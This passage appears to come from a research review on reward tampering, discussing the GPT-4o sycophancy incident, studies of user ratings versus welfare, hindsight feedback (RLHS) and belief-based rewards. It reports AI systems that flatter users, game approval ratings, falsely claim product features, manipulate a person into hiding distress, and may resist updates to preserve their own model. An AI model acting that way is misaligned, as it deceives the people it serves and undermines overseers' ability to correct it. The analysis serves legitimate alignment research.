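The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term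 feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off, but the automated tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided to go ahead based on the users' reactions. User approval is a poor test for sycophancy, because people may like a model that has learned to please them at the expense of helping them.

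The case shows that the problem can occur in a widely used product, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. The update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and training data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the update with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings. The two posts also do not report how users fared after talking to the flattering version.

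*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues at Meta, 2026) has since described more precisely what can go wrong with such ratings. It reports on 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained smaller models to predict users' reactions and considered using the predictions as a reward. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed, so a model that predicted thumbs-up favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, and the prediction model came to favour flattery.

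In these cases, the chatbot could collect reward by imitating messages that usually get a thumbs-up, without changing anyone's opinions or mood. That is closer to reward gaming than to tampering. Nie and colleagues decided against using the predictions directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, and kept them as one of several scores for selecting training examples. But their goal was to increase engagement, so the project offers no independent measure of whether users were better off.

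### Approval compared with how people fared

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined real users' ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. An automated classifier searched more than 500,000 rated interactions for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements to the chatbot, or let it make personal decisions for them. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of these received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

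The results were different when the researchers looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was still above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted on the chatbot's advice or judgements against their own values. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to whether users were aware of the harm. People who come to believe in a conspiracy don't usually know they have been misled, whereas the classifier often identified the other harms from users' expressions of regret. The low ratings for those harms are therefore partly a result of how the researchers found the cases.

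These data can't show that the risky replies caused the higher ratings. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated safer replies. In a separate sample of ordinary use, the most severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model's scores to select among them. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not much change the share of disempowering replies. A reward based on more than user approval may therefore neither encourage nor discourage such replies.

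Randomised trials give firmer evidence that people can rate a system highly and still have worse outcomes later. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people. Some talked about personal matters every other day with a chatbot that supported their views, and others with a neutral one. Participants found the supportive chatbot more helpful and understanding. But on the study's seven-point scale, those who used it were less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 against 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with others. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a supportive, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the supportive one.

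The difference in satisfaction is small and comes from a self-reported measure that the researchers preregistered as exploratory. But the measure covers a part of life that a rating of the chatbot would miss, and it moved in the opposite direction.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 2,028 British adults for four weeks. They adjusted the internal activity of a language model to make it more or less inclined to seek a personal relationship with the user. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. People were also sadder about conversations with those versions ending, but didn't find them more helpful. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to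 psychological or social health. A developer who compared only first impressions would have overestimated how much people would like the relationship-seeking versions a few weeks later.

Approval and benefit can also go together. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) reports a trial in which an AI chatbot helped people make progress on their goals. Immediately afterwards, people recommended the chatbot more highly than a written questionnaire (an average score of 6.83 compared with 5.47) or a control task, though its advantage in satisfaction had shrunk after two weeks. An observed signal can be a reasonable guide to welfare when the easiest way to earn approval is to help people.

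In the trials by Ibrahim and Kirk and their colleagues, the researchers built behaviour into the chatbots and measured its effects. These trials show that approval could reward the wrong behaviour, and the simulations by Williams and colleagues show that a system trained on approval can learn such behaviour. None of these studies trained a system on real users' reactions and then measured how those same users fared, so the size of the effect in deployed products remains uncertain.

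### Feedback after the consequences

If people approve of bad advice because they haven't yet seen its results, a natural remedy is to ask them later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. The customer has to predict what will happen, and the assistant can influence her prediction, whereas the earlier theory of partly informed evaluators concerned people who can't see everything that has already happened.

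In each scenario, the assistant knew the features and prices of three products, and a simulated customer had to ask about them. She might need a television with 8K resolution when none of the three had it. Liang and colleagues scored buying nothing as 0 and buying a product without the required feature as −1. The score for a suitable purchase was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,000 would have been enough scored about 0.67.

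Researchers trained some assistants on customers' ratings from straight after the conversation, and others on ratings from after the customer had learned how her decision turned out. They call the second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), because a language model simulated the outcome. In one version of the experiment, immediate feedback raised the average rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true value of the customers' decisions fell to −0.71. The assistant had learned to claim features that the products lacked. With hindsight feedback, the average rating was lower (0.41), but the true value was 0.18.

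Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use two of the trained assistants. They compared the participants' ratings before and after they learned what they had bought:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

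The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings. But people who used the one trained on immediate feedback would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claims about the product. The assistant can still affect the outcome by changing what the customer buys, which is its job, but it can't earn a good rating by making her too optimistic. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. The true value was still positive, at 0.12, when the small assistant model itself simulated the outcomes.

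Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how long to wait. Suppose an evaluator compares two interactions after seeing N steps of their consequences. The error in the difference she sees between their values is at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each later step counts relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 3.1 after ten steps and about 0.05 after fifty. The proof assumes that the evaluator is more likely to choose the better interaction the larger the difference she sees, and that her preferences stay the same.

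Feedback in hindsight is therefore closer to welfare, but it is still an observed signal, and it reflects only the consequences the person has seen. In the human study, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, which would not by itself tell them they had overpaid. The problem was more serious in the advice experiment by Williams and colleagues. Its simulated users gave later ratings after taking the risky step but before any lasting harm could appear, and the chatbot learned to push them towards that step.

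*Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for well-being, proposes asking willing users how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate their systems and train on them only where research had shown them to be valid. Validation matters because a measure taken later can still miss well-being. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), for example, the "long-term" goal of a recommendation system is largely that users keep coming back.

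Suppose the designers stop using Ann's camera and instead ask her a month later how content she is, with the same deductions as before. Faking the camera picture now earns only 2, because she still feels as bad as before and says so. Teaching her to hide her distress can still earn 8, because she may answer 9 if she has learned that complaints are unwelcome. If a friend she trusts asked her instead, she might honestly answer 2, which would cut that reward to 1. But if the assistant has talked her into expecting little, she will honestly answer 9 whoever asks, and the assistant will earn 8, compared with 5 for treating the cause of her distress.

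## Rewarding the agent's beliefs about the hidden state

A belief-based reward still depends on signals, but only through the agent's interpretation of them. An agent that has taped a picture over a camera knows that the camera no longer shows the room, so the picture need not change what the agent believes about the room. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, developed this idea after years of argument over his earlier proposal to reward machines when people looked and sounded happy.

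### From happy faces to a model of the world

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that fixed laws could not control a very intelligent machine, because laws are ambiguous and the machine might search for loopholes. He wanted engineers to build in values instead. A simple machine would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. The engineers would then wire the trained recogniser into a more powerful machine as its source of reward. This is an estimate-based reward, with the recogniser as the separate model.

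Hibbard also suggested that the machine could learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and use those predictions as additional values. He warned against reducing everything to one number, because a machine that maximised average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that the machine might produce the expressions without the people. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), an email to a discussion list, quotes an early version of the objection, in which vast numbers of tiny mannequins satisfy the recogniser. The machine would appear to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind acts on a model of the world, and that the machine's model would connect happiness with family, food, freedom and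 friends, and unhappiness with hunger, loneliness and drug addiction. He gave the example that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but his model of the world never led him to consider replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

This reply anticipates Hibbard's later proposal but doesn't answer the objection. If the reward is the recogniser's output, a machine with an excellent model of the world will use that model to predict what raises the output, including mannequins if they raise it. The model helps only if the reward is defined in terms of the people represented in the model.

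In a draft book chapter of 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that any superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by such pictures. He added that he had revised the proposal in 2004 so that the machine would keep relearning how to recognise happiness, guided by the agreement of the people it currently recognised. Yudkowsky (2006), replying under the same heading, saw no relevant difference. He argued that a young machine can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to teach it that they don't count. Once it can make them, the number of faces outweighs its makers' disapproval.

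Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* (2008) sets out the argument in more detail. Suppose the training examples label some photographs of smiles as positive and photographs of frowns, cats and boats as negative. These labels fit a concept of smiling that includes molecular smiley faces just as well as one that excludes them. The people who supplied the labels would reject the concept that includes them, but the machine can't learn this from the data. Yudkowsky adds that even a recogniser that agreed with Hibbard about every face would not be enough, because the machine could wire real faces into permanent smiles.

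Yudkowsky seems to have the stronger argument, because Hibbard's reply addresses what the machine can distinguish, while the dispute is about what it is rewarded for. The argument about labels shows only that the labels leave the boundary open, not that a particular machine will draw it in the wrong place. But a better recogniser would not remove the incentive to produce permanent smiles. To remove it, the reward has to depend on people's inner states.

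### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard proposed basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the hidden state in *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011). The paper responds to Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which lets an agent replace its own observations. Hibbard begins with the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about their happiness and judges it from his mental model of them, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would make the model less accurate. He can also watch a film without updating that model, because he knows the film is make-believe.

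The corresponding agent computes its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise, in two steps. It first infers a model q of its environment from its history h, which contains its past actions and observations. It then averages over the sequences of hidden states z that the model considers possible:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

If an agent gives a 90 per cent chance that Ann's contentment is 3 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 8, and utility equals contentment, the expected utility is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.5. The history the agent uses to form these beliefs has to include its actions as well as its observations, because otherwise it could not account for having covered its own camera.

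The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard proposes writing a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and having the program search the learned model for structures that match it. If the program finds none, the agent fails or keeps learning. Hibbard accepts that this can't work in arbitrary environments, but he thinks designers know enough about the physical world for it to work there.

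Hibbard tests the idea on two small examples. In the first, there are three switches. The agent can see two of them, and it earns 1 at each step if it correctly guesses the position of the third. The hidden switch always copies the position that one of the visible switches had a step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching knows the answer. The agent can also replace its view of the switches with anything it likes. He proves that it won't, because the switch being copied departs from its usual pattern at random about once in a hundred steps, and an agent that has replaced its view misses these departures. By the rules of the example, after 70 steps without looking it would guess correctly only about 72 per cent of the time, and in the long run no better than chance.

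In the second example, the agent has to predict a switch that it can see. It could choose a picture that matches its prediction every time, but the specification refers to the switch itself. The agent can learn to distinguish the switch from the picture because the switch's position reappears when the agent stops faking the picture, so something behind the picture must have stored it. An agent that watches the switch earns an average of 0.875 per step, compared with 0.5 for one that keeps looking at its own pictures.

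Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove anything about a broad class of agents. Both examples also reward the agent directly for being right, whereas Ann's assistant would be rewarded when she was content, and accuracy would help it only by improving its decisions. The agent can't change the hidden state in either example, but an assistant acts on the person whose state determines its reward. Hibbard also notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer gain anything by observing.

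### Why a covered camera no longer pays

With a belief-based reward, Ann's assistant starts with a belief about Ann and chooses an action. When the next camera reading arrives, the assistant updates its belief using the reading and its memory of the action. The reward function then computes the reward from the updated belief.

Suppose the assistant has fed the camera a false picture. The camera now reads 10, but the assistant would have expected that reading whatever Ann's condition, so it learns nothing about her from it and still believes that her contentment is 3. If it has taught her to hide her distress, it likewise knows why she looks cheerful. The table compares the rewards for its actions, assuming that it predicts their effects correctly and that the reward depends on its belief about her present contentment.

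| Action | Camera reading minus cost | Believed contentment minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Feed the camera a false picture | 9 | 2 |
| Teach her to hide distress | 8 | 1 |
| Talk her into expecting little | 8 | 8 |
| Treat the cause of her distress | 5 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 3 | 3 |

Both ways of interfering with the signal now earn less than doing nothing. Persuading Ann to expect little still earns 8, because it actually makes her content.

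The camera still gives the assistant useful information. Suppose the treatment has worked, but there is an even chance that Ann's distress will return next month. If it returns, she will be at 3 unless the assistant treats her again. If it doesn't, she will stay at 8. An assistant with a working camera treats her only if she needs it, and earns (5 + 8)/2 = 6.5 on average. Without the camera, it earns 5 if it always treats her and an average of 5.5 if it never does. Covering the camera would therefore reduce its average reward next month by 1, in addition to the deduction for the act itself.

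The 2019 version of the reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues represents this in a diagram drawn from the agent's point of view, in which each node stands for what the agent believes about a variable. The reward is attached to the believed state S. The condition of the camera, Θ, can then affect a later reward only along a path such as

Θ₂ → O₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃.

This path passes through the agent's own action A₂, so, by the rule about later actions, the agent's only motive for influencing the camera is to get better information. The same was true when the reward depended directly on Ann's contentment. As far as the agent can tell, rewarding its belief about the state is equivalent to rewarding the state itself.

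### Why the agent does not delude itself

A diagram drawn from outside looks less reassuring. The agent's belief is a physical thing, stored somewhere in a computer, and it has its own node B. There is now a directed path from the agent's action through the camera and its later belief to the reward:

A₁ → Θ₂ → O₂ → B₂ → R₂

The agent might then try to make its own beliefs more cheerful. Whether it gains by this depends on how it evaluates its plans.

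In the procedure Everitt and colleagues describe, the agent infers the present state from its history, then simulates the states and observations that would result from each policy it could follow. An agent with an observation-based reward adds up R(O) over the simulated observations, while the agent they recommend adds up R(S) over the simulated states. This is the only important difference between the two procedures. In a simulation where the assistant fakes the picture, Ann is still in distress. Even if the assistant would later believe the picture, that would add nothing to the plan's score, because the assistant scores the plan by what it believes now.

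A designer could also build an agent that does want to delude itself, by having it simulate its future beliefs and add up R(B). Suppose Ann's assistant can erase its memory of faking the picture, with no further deduction from its score. Afterwards it would see a reading of 10 and believe it. An assistant rewarded on its future beliefs would score this plan at 10 − 1 = 9, while one that judges by its present beliefs would score it at 2. Everitt and colleagues compare the temptation to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which lets people believe the world is perfect.

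The erased memory is essential to this example. If H₂ is the agent's history after its next observation, the laws of probability require that

E(E(S₂ | H₂)) = E(S₂).

An agent that keeps its memory and updates correctly can't expect more observations alone to raise its estimate on average. An assistant that remembers faking the picture expects to keep believing that Ann is at 3. Rewarding its future estimate of her contentment therefore gives the same result as rewarding its present prediction of it, unless the assistant can corrupt its memory or reasoning.

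This also assumes that the reward is proportional to the estimate. Suppose instead that the assistant receives 1 whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure that Ann is content, and that it is 60 per cent sure. If it doesn't ask her how she is, it receives 1 for certain. If it asks and learns the truth, it receives 1 only 60 per cent of the time, so it does better by not asking. If the threshold were 95 per cent, it would receive 0 by not asking and 0.6 on average by asking. A small change in the reward rule can therefore change whether the assistant does better by asking.

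Everitt and colleagues also check their argument with a diagram that includes the agent's memory as a node. Memory can affect reward only through the agent's later actions, so the agent has an incentive to keep its memory as informative as possible. They say this diagram covers many, but not all, kinds of belief tampering.

Hibbard uses similar reasoning about an agent that can rewrite its own utility function. The agent would judge any change by its current function, so it would see no improvement in switching to one that rewards self-delusion. His proof assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only when it gains by doing so.

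These arguments apply to agents that plan with an explicit model. Everitt and colleagues say in a footnote that the question may be subtler for agents without one. An agent that learns by trial and error is rewarded after it acts. If that reward is computed from its beliefs at that point, training may strengthen any behaviour that happened to make those beliefs too optimistic. The agent would not need to plan the deception. The chatbots trained on simulated approval learned in much this way, from random variation in their replies.

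### When the planner exploits the model

Systems that plan with a learned model often find plans that score very well in the model and badly in reality, which looks like self-delusion. It happens because a search over many plans tends to select ones whose value the model overestimates. Suppose the assistant's model wrongly predicts that a supplement would raise Ann's contentment to 10 at a cost of 1. The supplement scores 9, higher than any other option, so the assistant buys it, but her contentment stays at 3.

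Everitt and colleagues reconcile this with their claims by distinguishing two meanings of "agent". If the agent is the whole system, both the model and the search for plans, it has no incentive to corrupt its own beliefs, because it uses them to choose. But if the agent is only the search, the model is its environment, and the search gains by finding plans that the model overrates. The search then has an incentive to exploit the model's errors, even though nothing has altered the model.

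They expect this failure to be milder than tampering because it usually makes the system ineffective, while a system that tampers may remain very capable. That is reasonable for a robot that falls over, but less reassuring for Ann, who goes without treatment while her assistant pursues a plan that doesn't work. The assistant should at least discover the error if it keeps observing her and correcting its model.

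### What changed between the two versions of the paper

The 2019 paper states its conclusions without conditions. Agents that optimise what it calls model-based rewards have no incentive to tamper with observations (Claim 10). None of the agents in the paper has an incentive to tamper with its beliefs (Claim 11). Since these beliefs are the input to the reward function, agents with model-based rewards have no incentive to tamper with that input either (Claim 12).

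The surrounding text was more cautious, warning that people may be unable to read the agent's beliefs and that the way the agent stores them may change as it learns. The agent may also store its beliefs about the camera and the world together, and the reward function has to separate them. To count diamonds, it must use the beliefs about real diamonds and exclude those about fake ones.

The 2021 version builds these problems into the analysis by representing the belief as a separate object that the reward function has to interpret. Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function can accurately determine from the agent's belief whether the task is done. If it can't, the agent may collect reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. The belief also has to represent progress on the task, which requires that observations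 sometimes reveal that progress.

A reward function can misread an assistant's beliefs if training changes how the assistant stores them. Suppose an assistant is 90 per cent sure that Ann is in pain and stores this as the pair (0.9, 0.1), with pain first. After further training, it stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If nobody updates the reward function, it will treat near-certain pain as near-certain comfort and reward the assistant for Ann's suffering. Ann's condition and the assistant's knowledge of it are unchanged, but the assistant's later actions will pursue the opposite goal.

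How an agent responds to this possibility depends on whether its planning accounts for changes to its own predictive model. If it does, the agent can foresee that a future version of itself may work against its present goal, and it may want to prevent that. It may therefore have an instrumental goal of preserving its predictive model (Claim 8). For example, Ann's assistant might resist an update that would improve its understanding of her, though it would have less reason to resist if the engineers made a matching change to the reward function.

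Other agents plan as if their present model will choose all their later actions, even though it may not. They calculate that a change to the model would not affect what they do, so they have no instrumental goal to influence the predictive model, either by causing a change or by preventing one (Claim 9). The assistant would accept the update but would also do nothing to protect its model from an accident. Everitt and colleagues discuss the same choice for reward functions and say it depends on whether protection from accidents matters more than the user's freedom to make changes. They suggest that some common learning algorithms may naturally ignore such changes while others take them into account.

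Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model is *private*, meaning that the model and its beliefs affect the world only through the agent's actions. Privacy may be hard to ensure for an assistant that looks after people. For example, the model is no longer private if a nurse responds to the assistant's beliefs instead of the camera reading. Making the beliefs easy to read would help engineers check the reward function, but it would also tempt other people to act on them.

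### Whether reward teaches an agent the hidden state

A designer might hope that an agent will learn to represent the state because it needs to in order to earn reward. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested this on puzzles whose hidden states he knew exactly. Each puzzle is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a limited number of states that moves between them as symbols arrive. The agent sees every symbol but never the state. At each step it has a 50% chance of choosing the symbol, and otherwise the symbol is random. It earns a reward of 1 if the machine finishes in a target state. In one puzzle, that means the sequence must contain an even number of 1s.

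The reward depends directly on the hidden state, which is possible because the experimenter built the world. Allchin compared each agent's success with that of the best possible play. He also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the true state from activity in the agent's neural network. In separate tests, the networks could represent the states when trained directly to do so.

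Agents failed the probe test on 106 of 153 new puzzles. In 103 of the puzzles, no symbol ever brings two different states together, so the agent can never forget what came before. Agents failed on 86 of these, compared with 20 of the other 50. A more flexible probe gave nearly the same result, which makes it less likely that the simple probe missed information that was there in another form.

Most of the agents that failed the test also earned little reward. Only 2 of the 106 reached 85 per cent of the best possible success, so in these puzzles agents rarely did well without representing the state. But in a puzzle where the sequence had to end with 1000, the agent achieved only 41 per cent of the best possible success even though the probe could read the state well. An engineer who looked only at the reward could not tell whether an agent had failed to represent the state or had represented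 it and still acted badly.

The probe did better when observations were more informative. In a puzzle about whether a binary number is divisible by five, Allchin added a channel that showed either the true state or random noise. When the channel showed only noise, the probe beat always guessing the most common state by 14 percentage points. The margin rose to 38 points when the channel revealed the state one time in ten, and to 47 when the network also had to predict the channel. This fits Everitt and colleagues' argument that training an agent to predict its observations encourages it to represent the state only if some observations reveal it.

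The puzzles are easier than Ann's case in that the symbols fully determine the state, so the agent only has to keep track of what it has seen, without weighing uncertain evidence. Agents often failed even at this, which is a reason for caution, although the networks were small and the results depended on the training method and the amount of training. In a preliminary test with larger language models, no agent earned high reward without representing the state.

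A belief-based reward can be good only if the agent's belief is accurate. Designers can't assume that training will produce an accurate belief, so they would have to check. Allchin could do this because he knew the true state at every step, but the designers in Ann's case have no record of how she is doing.

### A belief and the history behind it

Everitt and colleagues (2021) point out that a belief contains no more information than the history it summarises, so a reward computed from the full history of actions and observations can capture any task that a belief-based reward can. Their Claim 7 is that if some fixed rule for choosing actions reliably completes the task, a history-based reward can avoid input tampering by rewarding the agent only while it follows that rule. Such a reward is of little practical use, since programming the rule directly would be easier. Beliefs are more convenient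 because they condense a long history.

Rewarding beliefs about a hidden state therefore still rewards signals. The assistant's belief about Ann comes from camera readings, her words, its memory of its own actions and its starting assumptions. A reward based on this belief is harder to game than one based on the latest reading, because a reading of 10 is weak evidence if the assistant remembers faking the picture. But if two different states of Ann's welfare produce the same history, they also produce the same belief. If Ann had learned to hide her distress before the assistant arrived, and nothing she said or did revealed it, the assistant would receive the same reward as if she were content. The reward could encourage the assistant to look for a question that she would answer differently if she were content, but only if such a question exists.

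## Whether the inferred state is the real one

Belief-based and estimate-based rewards both depend on an accurate judgement of how the person is doing. A critic of both designs could argue as follows:

- Nobody observes welfare, so any reward for it has to come from an estimator, a procedure that turns data into a judgement of how the person is doing.
- The agent can influence the data.
- Where the estimator errs, the agent gains by bringing about the error.

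If all of this is true, rewarding inferred welfare gives the agent much the same incentive as rewarding smiles. The argument is good, but some of its steps are weaker than others.

### Where the objection is strong and where it is weak

Welfare is almost certainly hidden. Some hidden variables become observable when somebody builds a better instrument. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of Neptune, which astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. But no instrument makes contentment directly observable, and brain scans, diaries and long interviews only add to the data from which somebody has to infer it.

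Existing estimators of people's inner states have the same limit. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes language models that imitate users and also generate a hidden "evaluation state", which can include a rating and the user's thoughts. It reports that this hidden information is highly valuable for training assistants. But one of its main tests is how well the simulated ratings match real ones, and even a user's private rating is not the same as her welfare.

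The assistant can't influence some data, such as last year's medical records, but that also means the designers can't use those records to tell whether it has helped Ann since. To reward it for helping her, they need some data that it can affect. Their best hope is to find data that it can affect *only* by changing how she is. A private conversation between Ann and a friend comes closer to this than a camera does, unless the assistant can influence what she tells her friends.

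The weakest claim is that the agent gains from the estimator's errors. It gains only if it can predict and produce an error that raises the estimate, and if doing so takes less effort than a real improvement. Suppose the engineers have secured the camera and a separate model estimates Ann's contentment from her face. If the model treats her expression as accurate, the assistant still earns 8 points for teaching her to hide her distress and 5 for treatment. Her actual contentment is 2 when she hides her distress, so 7 of the assistant's 8 points come from the error.

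Making the model discount all cheerful faces doesn't necessarily help, because it can discourage treatment before it discourages concealment. Suppose the model assigns a probability p to any cheerful face concealing a contentment of 2. Teaching Ann to hide her distress then earns 8 − 7p and treatment earns 5 − 6p, so hiding earns more for every value of p. Doing nothing still earns 3, because the model treats a sad face as accurate. Once p exceeds one third, treatment earns less than doing nothing, but hiding still earns more than doing nothing until p reaches five sevenths.

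Suspicion works better when it responds to evidence. Suppose the model also reads a log of the assistant's conversations, which reveals the coaching with probability q and never raises a false alarm. Hiding now earns 8 − 7q on average and treatment still earns 5, so treatment beats hiding if q is above three sevenths, or about 43 per cent. The estimator can therefore be far from perfect and still remove the advantage of hiding. But the assistant gains from finding ways to coach Ann that the log doesn't reveal, which would lower q. And no improvement in the estimator changes the 8 points the assistant earns for talking her into expecting little.

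With a belief-based reward, the agent's own reasoning is the estimator and its memory is the log. But the agent also has to understand what its evidence means, which depends on the rule it uses to interpret what people do.

### Learning what a person wants from what she does

An agent can treat the correct reward function as a hidden fact and try to discover it, which Everitt and colleagues call *direct learning*. A well-known version comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016). A person and a robot play a game in which both receive the person's reward, but only she knows what it depends on, so the robot has to work this out from her behaviour. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the best joint strategy may be for the person to actively teach the robot rather than act as she would alone.

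The diagram has a hidden node W for what the user wants. The agent can't change W, and each reward depends on W and on the state of the world. W also influences the data the user provides, such as her choices, corrections and complaints. The agent can affect these data, but they lead to a reward only along a path such as

A₁ → data → A₂ → S₃ → R₃,

which passes through the agent's own later action. By the rule about later actions, the agent gains nothing by falsifying the data. This is Claim 4 in the paper by Everitt and colleagues: the only instrumental goal that a direct learning agent may have for the user's data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. The claim has three assumptions, and an assistant like Ann's could violate any of them:

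- *The data don't directly affect the state of the world.* If a nurse responds to Ann's complaints, the assistant may have a reason to provoke or suppress complaints that has nothing to do with learning.
- *What the user wants doesn't directly affect the state.* Ann acts on her own wishes, so data about them also help the assistant predict what she will do next. That gives it another reason to collect them.
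- *The reward doesn't depend on the data themselves.* If the designers add a bonus for every compliment, the assistant has a reason to fish for compliments.

When the assumptions hold, direct learning solves the problem in the grid with the expert and the fool. A direct learner that knows the fool approves of everything learns nothing from him, so it expects a value of 0 from collecting both the rock and the diamond. It expects a value of 1 if it asks the expert.

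### Why the designer has to supply the rule

The direct learner avoids the fool because it knows how the fool's answers relate to the user's tastes. In general, it needs a *likelihood function*, which gives the probability of each piece of data for every possible W, state and action. The designer has to specify this function because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, the agent never observes W or the resulting rewards and so can't learn the function from data within the model.

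More data of the same kind don't help. Suppose Ann answers "I'm fine" on 80 per cent of days. She may be fine on 80 per cent of days and always answer truthfully. Or she may be fine on only 20 per cent of days and claim to be fine on three-quarters of the others, which gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8. Both accounts predict the same answers, so the assistant could ask her every day for years without learning which is true. Several independent kinds of record might show that Ann has two hidden conditions and how each record varies with them, but the assistant still couldn't tell which condition is the good one unless the designer had told it what at least one of the records means.

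Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest deriving the likelihood from the assumption that people are *Boltzmann-rational*. Such a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), so she usually chooses better options but sometimes makes mistakes, and makes fewer when β is large. If β is 1 and accepting treatment is worth 1 more to Ann than refusing it, she accepts about 73 per cent of the time. The assistant can then infer the options' values to her from her choices.

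Everitt and colleagues object that this rule doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with, because corrupted data may not look like anyone's rational choices. An assistant could then do harm without any motive to deceive. Suppose its designers told it that a cheerful face always indicates contentment. It tries telling Ann that complaints are unwelcome, sees her face brighten, and concludes that the remark has helped her. From then on it expects 8 from discouraging complaints and 5 from treatment. It remembers what it did accurately, but it misreads her face because its rule is wrong.

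A wrong rule can also make the assistant too dismissive. A direct learning agent ignores data that it treats as uninformative. This is useful if the data are worthless, but if the designers overestimated how often Ann complains out of habit, the assistant may ignore her only honest complaint.

### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the assistant can't learn Ann's wishes together with her habits and biases from her behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her good sense and all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

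Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward function is. Suppose Ann has repeatedly turned down treatment. All the following accounts fit what she has done:

| What Ann wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what she does in each situation | She always takes the best immediate option |
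| Nothing | She behaves like this whatever she wants |
| To avoid doing what she does | She always takes the worst immediate option |
| Relief from her distress | She is mostly sensible, but fears being a nuisance |

Watching her for longer won't resolve this, because the theorem already assumes that the observer can predict her behaviour perfectly. An assistant that knows nothing else about her wishes also takes a serious risk whatever it does. Its *regret* is the difference between the best result it could have achieved for her and the result it does achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy, there is some reward function consistent with her behaviour under which the regret is at least half the maximum possible.

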